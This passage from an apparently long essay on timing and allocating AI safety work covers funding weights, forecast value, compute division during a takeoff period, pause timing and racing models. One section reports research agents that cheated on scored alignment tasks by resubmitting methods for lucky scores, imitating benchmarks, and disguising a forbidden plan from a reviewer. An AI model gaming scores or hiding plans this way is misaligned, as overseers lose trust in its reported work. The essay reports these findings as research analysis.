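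The essay applies these weights to someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree would make them 40 percent more effective from 2029 to 2036 and make no difference after that. With Greenblatt's weights alone, going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. With the adjusted weights, going straight to work scores 87 and taking the degree scores about 60.

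Multiplier warns that its multipliers may be completely wrong, because they come from median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 staff survey. But the multiplier for the years before 2029 only has to be above 1.2, rather than as high as three, for going straight to work to be a better choice than the degree.

A funder who uses a success curve would count neglect twice by also applying multipliers for it, because the curve already accounts for neglect. On the logistic curve, the multiplier for neglect can be far below one.

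### What success is worth at different dates

Arguments for early dates usually compare how much a project would lower the risk of AI takeover. Forethought replies that a funder should also ask how good the future would be if AI did not take over:

value of preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

Forethought compares three scenarios, in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, AI would probably improve very fast afterwards, and a small group could use it to seize power before institutions had time to react. In the 2045 scenario, institutions would have more warning, but authoritarian governments would probably control more of the future, and there would be more years in which a war or an engineered pandemic could happen first. Forethought judges the 2035 scenario the best of the three.

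William MacAskill and Mia Taylor each estimated the value of the future by multiplying four probabilities: that we avoid an extreme concentration of power, that we avoid other catastrophes, that people with good enough values hold power, and that they reflect on those values well. Taylor's result was 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while MacAskill's was 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates differ by a factor of four or five, but both are higher for 2035, Taylor's by 29 percent and MacAskill's by 54 percent. Someone choosing between the two scenarios should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by 30 to 50 percent more in that scenario.

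That correction is small compared with the effect of the success curve. For the two dates in the example, it would reduce the early date's advantage under the logarithmic curve from 9.3 to between 6 and 7. The low rating for 2045 also depends heavily on the forecast that China will gain ground on the United States. Anyone who doubts that forecast, or is less worried about China gaining ground, should rate late arrival higher than Forethought does.

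Forethought also distinguishes between money and labour. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, there is little time to start organisations or train researchers, so tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well. Experienced researchers and policy specialists can start at once. By 2035, funders would have had years to build up projects, and might be able to hire AI researchers too. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown 10 to 25 percent a year, and at those rates it would be two to six times its present size in eight years. Forethought therefore suggests that people who can do direct work now should focus on early dates, and that funders should plan for dates closer to 2035.

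### How much of today's work will count later

A late date favours today's work only if that work is still useful when AGI arrives. Ord notes that nine years before his 2026 essay there were no large language models, so anyone preparing for 2035 should expect similar changes in the technology. In the two-date example, if work lost relevance at 3 percent a year, 74 percent of the work done by the early date would still be useful ten years later. At 12 percent a year, 30 percent would still be useful.

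| Yearly loss of relevance | Logarithmic curve favours the early date by | Logistic curve favours the late date by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 times | 22 times |
| 3% | 13 times | 17 times |
| 12% | 31 times | 6.7 times |

On the logistic curve, the early date is the better target only if research loses relevance at more than about 31 percent a year. Work on one particular model could lose relevance that fast, but research skills and general theory seem unlikely to.

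Serial depth, however, is a reason to favour late dates. Suppose that aligning one kind of AI takes four discoveries, each taking three years and depending on the one before. If AGI arrives in ten years, no amount of money will complete all four in time. If it arrives in fifteen, work has to start within the next three years. This weakens the argument that funders can prepare for early arrival now and switch later, because more funding later can't make up for the lost years. Delaney makes the same exception for building a community, and suggests that some international agreements may also need many steps in sequence.

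Training and recruitment produce little at first and more later. Forethought's examples include supporting candidates for state or junior national office, who may use these posts to reach more influential ones. In the two-date example, 100 units of direct research lose relevance at 3 percent a year after the early date, while a training programme using the same resources produces nothing by the early date. To match the direct research, the programme has to produce about ten units of research by the late date for every unit put into it on the logarithmic curve, but only 0.8 units on the logistic curve.

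If each recruit's contribution grew at the historical rate of the effective altruism community, a unit would become between 2.6 and 9.3 units after ten years. Recruitment would then fall short on the logarithmic curve, though only narrowly at the highest growth rate, and succeed easily on the logistic one. Ord guessed in 2014 that an hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work, which would be enough on either curve. The actual return on an extra recruit could be much lower than the community's growth rate, since some people would have joined anyway.

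### Spreading work across dates

Ord argues that the field should treat its work as a portfolio covering the whole range of plausible dates. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging to betting on early dates, and give too little support to projects that take five years or more.

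Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that AI that transforms the world will arrive within that time, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. If somebody's best option before considering AI timelines would take five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it would still be their best option about half the time after considering them.

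This argument gets weaker as timelines get shorter. For someone who puts a 60 percent chance on arrival within five years, the book keeps only 40 percent of its value, so it has to be two and a half times as good as the quickest alternative to be worth writing. Ord thinks gaps of that size between a person's best and second-best options are common. In 2009 he helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. It now has more than 10,000 members, and he credits it with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. But successes like this are easy to remember, and they are weak evidence of how often such projects fail.

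The best way to divide the field's total effort between periods depends on how quickly returns diminish within each one. Suppose that work aimed at one period is useless in the others and that the benefit in each period grows with the logarithm of the effort. The best split is then proportional to the weights. Using Multiplier's figures, 44 percent of the effort would go to preparing for the years before 2029 and 13 percent to the years after 2036. If the benefit instead grows with the square root of effort, the best split is proportional to the squares of the weights, so about 63 percent would go to the earliest period and only 6 percent to the latest.

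If returns follow an S-shaped curve, splitting a small budget evenly across several periods can be wasteful, because each period may get too little to move past the flat start of the curve. As with spending rates, a small donor will usually do the most good by supporting the period that the rest of the field has most neglected relative to its importance, rather than by copying the ideal split.

Another way to hedge is to choose work that doesn't depend on a particular arrival date. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan favours methods that developers can use at any time, because timelines are uncertain. A method that is ready now has its full value if AGI arrives next year, and may still be useful if AGI arrives later. But research that needs ten years of groundwork can't meet this standard, so if every organisation followed it, the field would be badly prepared for late arrival.

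### What better forecasts are worth

A funder could also pay for better forecasts before choosing. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated what these would be worth using his two earlier spending models, one for a funder's money and one for a community's capacity. He took a short set of timelines, with a median of 2027, and a medium set from Metaculus, with a median of 2039. He found the best spending schedule for each set, then calculated how well it would do if the other set were right.

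| Model | Correct timelines | Utility with the wrong schedule | Utility with the right schedule | Gain reported by Cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Money | Medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity | Short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity | Medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

Cook presents the model's 18 and 45 percent gains as examples. They apply to one pair of timelines, a medium level of difficulty and his own guesses for the other inputs. They also assume a change from complete certainty in one set of timelines to complete certainty in the other, which ordinary forecasting work will rarely come close to achieving.

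In both models, the gain is larger for someone who was wrongly certain of short timelines, because they would have spent resources that could have grown for years. In his summary, Cook attributes the larger gain to people who move from medium to short timelines, but this contradicts his worked figures and the rest of his analysis.

Smaller changes in the probability of short timelines bring little gain. Cook found almost none from changes of less than 10 percentage points, and very little from a move between 40 and 60 percent. This is expected near the best schedule, where the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. A change of 20 percentage points is a fifth as large as a change from 0 to 100 percent, so by this rule it matters about a twenty-fifth as much.

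Cook's figures for money also put an upper limit on the value of perfect foresight to a funder who thinks both sets of timelines equally likely. Following the medium schedule gives an average utility of (0.178 + 0.172) / 2 = 0.175. Knowing the correct timelines in advance would raise this to (0.213 + 0.172) / 2, or about 0.193. Perfect foresight is therefore worth at most 0.018, a gain of 10 percent, and less if a compromise schedule does better than the medium one. A funder who had to choose between the two original schedules should pick the short one only if they gave short timelines a probability above 56 percent.

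These numbers leave out the other uses of a forecast, such as deciding which research to fund or whether to take a degree. Cook's models vary only the pace of spending and its split between research and influence. Cook thought funders were spending too slowly under either set of timelines, so a donor could support faster spending without deciding which set was right.

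## Dividing computing power once AI does research

In the earlier models, funders buy human researchers' time. By 2026 AI systems could do some alignment research, and how much they do depends largely on how many chips they get. Computing power, or *compute*, is already scarce inside AI companies, and it then becomes the scarce input to alignment research too.

More of the work may also fall in the last months before AGI. McAleese's head counts imply that the technical field doubled in about three years, while Gan assumes that a leading laboratory's compute doubles every six months. If safety research gets a constant share of that compute, half of all safety compute ever used will have been used in the latest six months. Changing how a company uses its chips in the final half-year might then add more to the research stock than a decade of grants, but only if compute can replace researchers.

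### What automated researchers can do

Anthropic's fellows programme has produced some evidence on this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built research agents from the model Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known faults to fix in small, freely available models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

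Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

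The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each one, their top-scoring method also helped on a benchmark they had not been told about. Methods that the researchers picked for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage because they, unlike the humans, could revise their methods after seeing scores. Taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' result. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

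Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chip for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

In another test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that same score, so the result is weak evidence about faults outside the audit.

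All ten faults already had benchmarks, but some of the hardest alignment problems have none, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report, or supervising work that people can't judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on such problems could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A developer would then be confident that the next model was safe when it wasn't. This could happen even if no AI system was trying to sabotage the research.

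Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The count includes only cheating that a monitor detected, and cheating would be harder to detect in work that has no reliable score.

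These limits reduce what cheap automated work can add to the success curve. Suppose that four fifths of alignment work can be scored reliably and that AI makes this part 40 times cheaper. If the other fifth still needs people, the whole job gets only about four and a half times cheaper. Progress is also limited when tests must run one after another. An agent can test dozens of methods in two days if each test takes half an hour, but if a fault appears only after a model has worked on its own for three days, the agent can complete only ten successive tests in a month.

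### A worked example of the last months

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes four rules for slowing the leading American companies:

- a temporary pause, during which all compute serves customers
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research
- a ban on using a model for AI research until, say, nine months after its training ends
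- a limit on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors

The second rule requires publication because regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. A company that disguised capability work as safety research would have to share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

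The AI Futures Project illustrates the limit on risk with a *takeoff period*, the time from when AI automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. In its example, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. A well-run limit on risk would cut that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

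The group estimates that China is now four to eight months behind the United States. But much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The United States could therefore delay for roughly a year before losing its lead.

The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the figures only as an example. The 1 percent limit also depends on how long the period lasts. A 40 percent risk spread over three companies and 18 months comes to about 1 percent per company per month, but about 0.6 percent if the slowdown stretches the period to 30 months.

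### Gan's model

Gan built a model around this example in two working papers of November 2026. A laboratory divides its compute, K, among capability research (share x), safety research (share s) and customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Three equations describe what follows:

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

dR/dt = a × 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05))

hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × exp(−R)

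- F is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end.
- φ(F) is the speed of research for a given amount of compute. It rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster.
- R is the research stock, measured by the protection it gives. Adding 0.69 to R halves the hazard of every later model.
- a is *safety productivity*, how much protection a given amount of safety research buys, relative to a fitted value of 1.
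- h(F) is *state hazard*, the danger per month of running a model with capability F.
- k(F) is *step hazard*, the danger per unit of capability gained, such as the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows.

*Hazard* is the rate of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. Because it is a rate, it can exceed 1. For instance, a constant hazard of 1.2 a month gives a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H).

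As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's analysis of risk, slowing down adds months of state hazard but leaves step hazard unchanged, so it helps only if the extra time produces useful safety research. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, the minimum compute shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The ban on using recent models for research would raise it more, by 16.8 points, because most of the delay it adds comes late in the period, when the models are most dangerous.

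Because of the square root in the second equation, adding compute speeds up learning less than proportionally. Moving all compute into safety research multiplies that research's share by 20 but makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

### Where the numbers come from

None of the important inputs was measured. The length of the takeoff period, the risks of 75 and 40 percent, the number of companies and how much delay is feasible all come from the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the compute shares, the shape of the learning equation, an even split between state and step hazard, and a hazard that rises steeply with capability. As a result, three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months.

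Gan estimates safety productivity by fitting the model to the group's two figures for the chance of catastrophe, 75 percent without the limit on risk and 40 percent with it. Gan treats the limit as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with safety research continuing at its usual 5 percent share. For the model to match both figures, each month of safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

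If the group had guessed a regulated risk of 50 percent instead of 40, the same method would have given a safety productivity about 30 percent lower.

Both papers have a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the text. Gan reports checking all the output and takes responsibility for it. Even if the algebra is right, the numbers could be badly wrong, so the results are best read as what the AI Futures Project's guesses would imply if safety research worked roughly as the equations assume.

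### Promising both a risk limit and a deadline

Suppose a regulator promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Gan sets the ceiling at 4.92 percent a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each.

With no safety research, state hazard alone would reach 2.82 a month at the end of the takeoff period. The rest is arithmetic:

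2.82 / 0.0492 ≈ 57, which is about 5.8 halvings

5.8 halvings × 2.9 months per halving ≈ 17.2 months

17.2 months / 30 months ≈ 0.57

The 2.9-month figure holds if safety productivity equals the fitted value and all compute goes to safety research. The 30 months are the 18 months at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value, the laboratory can't learn enough in time, whatever order it works in. A regulator who can't rule out half the fitted productivity therefore can't honestly make both promises.

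Passing this test doesn't mean that the plan will work, because the test leaves no compute for capability research. The result also depends on how dangerous full speed is. Someone who puts that danger at 25 percent instead of 75, with the same ceiling and safety productivity, needs only a 12-fold reduction in state hazard. That takes about 10.5 months, so the two promises could both be kept even if research were much less productive.

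Gan also gives a plan that keeps both promises, called *learn-then-replay*. For 12 months the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and holds capability constant. Then it follows the full-speed development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and the rest can go to safety research.

This plan requires safety productivity to be at least 0.69 times the fitted value. That is higher than 0.57 mainly because the plan also has to cover step hazard, which doubles the total hazard at full pace, so the total has to be halved one more time.

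At the fitted productivity, the plan leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The plan's risk rises to 8 percent if productivity is 0.69. But customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning reduces that loss to 4.1 percent and leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe.

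Most of the protection comes from the learning rather than the ceiling. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent.

If research turns out less productive than expected, a regulator who insists on the ceiling has to accept more delay. In the scenario, the ceiling requires 25 months of delay at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter. A regulator who instead fixes compute shares knows the dates in advance but has to accept whatever risk remains.

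### Who gives up the compute

A less drastic option is to move some compute from customers to safety research and leave capability research unchanged. In Gan's second paper, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If the laboratory does most of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, and no model is delayed.

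In a version where full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the same policy lowers the risk to 14 percent. This reduction is much smaller in percentage points, but the policy cuts total hazard by nearly half in both versions.

The extra compute could also come from capability research. That slows the arrival of stronger models and gives safety research more time. But it also delays the end of the takeoff period, when the laboratory needs fewer chips for capability research and can use the others to serve customers.

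In the baseline, it is better to take compute for safety work only from customers if they will receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period. Below that share, some should come from capability research as well. Gan found that safety work using only compute taken from customers came within one percentage point of the best tested policy that also slowed capability research, so at this budget the choice between them makes little difference to risk.

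The initial division of compute also affects whether compute for safety research should come from capability research or from customers. Gan reports that, according to one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, cutting it causes a smaller loss than cutting the customers' share, even if customers could use all the compute this frees. The same is true when the regulator wants much more safety research than the baseline budget can support, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last.

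### When waiting gains more than it costs

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, takes up the choice of when to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Waiting makes the launch safer, but humanity might die out from another cause in the meantime. The chance of a good future is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. The best moment comes when the yearly percentage gain in the second chance has fallen to the yearly risk of extinction. If b is that background risk and launch risk falls at a rate r, this gives:

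launch risk worth accepting = b / (b + r)

If b is 0.1 percent a year and launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until launch risk is about 1 percent. A government that thinks it has a 1 percent yearly chance of being destroyed would accept a launch risk of about 9 percent. Binder therefore warns that sharing a safety technique could raise the overall risk, as it could with the profit-seeking developers discussed earlier.

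Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets much shorter waits by counting the deaths of people alive today. He assumes that they die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, and that a successful launch would cure ageing and cut this to about 0.07 percent. If m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch:

launch risk worth accepting = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With the same 10 percent yearly improvement, launching is worthwhile once the risk falls to 19 percent, instead of 1 percent. The table shows how long to wait under each formula if launch risk starts at 50 percent. Binder's column uses a background risk of 0.1 percent a year.

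| Yearly fall in launch risk | Wait under Binder's formula | Wait under Bostrom's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 170 years | None |
| 10% | 38 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 8.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |

Faster safety progress always shortens the wait in Binder's column, because safety improves sooner and the background risk is tiny. In Bostrom's column, very slow progress means launching immediately, because too many people would die before the launch became much safer.

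Most of the gap between the columns comes from an ethical choice. Binder counts only whether humanity reaches a good future, while Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out. Someone who cares about future generations has reason to wait much longer than Bostrom calculates. He says that his models don't support any particular policy on their own, partly because a badly designed pause could push AI development into secret or military projects.

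In Gan's model, the cost of waiting is the danger from AI systems that are already running. A short pause lowers the total hazard if:

m × A > w

Here m is the protection that a month of safety research adds, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of running the present model. At the start of the takeoff period, with safety research at its usual share, the left side is 0.119 and the right side is 0.002. The inequality reverses after 15.9 months, when the present model is very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

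Gan doesn't count deaths from ordinary causes, but including them would rarely matter here. At Bostrom's death rate, about 2.5 percent of people would die during a one-year pause, while the best 12-month pause in Gan's baseline cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points.

### Early or late in the takeoff period

A discovery made early can protect people from every later model, which is one reason Gan recommends doing customer-funded safety work early. The benefit of being early is small, though, because most of the hazard comes near the end. After a year at full speed, 89 percent of the total hazard is still ahead, so a little extra knowledge gained in month 12 is worth 89 percent as much as the same knowledge gained at the start.

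The loss to customers rises much faster. By month 12 the laboratory has four times as much compute and better models, so customers lose about 2.8 times as much from giving up one percentage point of compute as they did at the start.

The case for early work therefore rests heavily on the assumption that the speed of safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. Under that assumption, devoting one percent of the laboratory's chips to safety gives the same protection in month 12 as in month 0, although it is four times as much compute. If learning rose in proportion to the amount, the extra protection would outweigh the extra loss to customers, and month 12 would be the better time. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth. The low cost of automated researchers suggests that the amount matters, at least for problems with good benchmarks.

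Others expect later work to be more productive. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown is most valuable late in the takeoff, when more capable AI can help with alignment. Bostrom predicts a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones. He assumes that safety progress is very fast for weeks or months, somewhat slower for about another year, and much slower after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause often comes just before full deployment and lasts a few months to a few years.

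Gan tested when to hold a 12-month pause that shifts compute from capability research to safety research. The table shows results for different assumptions about how much more productive safety research becomes during the takeoff period and how much early knowledge is still useful at the end. Proceeding at full speed carries a 75 percent risk in every row.

| Productivity at the end, relative to the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
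|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A late pause is clearly better only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge loses value. Even then, waiting for the best month lowers the risk by only about three points, whereas losing half of the early knowledge doubles the remaining risk. Choosing research that will still apply to stronger models therefore matters more than finding the best month for a pause. This is the old problem of nearsightedness, except that knowledge goes out of date as capability rises rather than as years pass.

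The disagreement is also smaller than the words "early" and "late" suggest. Gan's takeoff period starts when AI can already automate software engineering, so an early pause in this model would come at a point that Ord or Cotton-Barratt, writing in 2014 and 2015, would have considered very late.

### Rivals that respond

The 12-month deadline in Gan's model represents a rival that never changes its behaviour. If the laboratory could delay by only six months, it would have 24 months to complete 17.2 months of learning, and the minimum safety productivity would rise from 0.57 to 0.72. If it could delay by two years, the minimum would fall to 0.41. An agreement that slowed a rival could therefore improve feasibility as much as a large improvement in safety research would.

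A real rival would react to the rule itself. The AI Futures Project hopes China might follow an American slowdown. Even if it doesn't, the project expects China to progress more slowly if the American models it can copy are less advanced. But a rival might see a pause as a chance to take the lead.

Racing models account for the rival's choices. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe, when great uncertainty is a reason to wait under standard investment theory. Tan models this as a preemption game, in which each side may act early because it fears that the other will act first, and the losses from failure can far exceed the money invested.

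Gan cites a simpler model of a race, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which each company chooses once how to divide its resources between speed and safety. Such a model can help explain why a company would neglect safety even if everyone would be better off with more of it. It can't show when during the takeoff period to do the safety work, because each company chooses only once.
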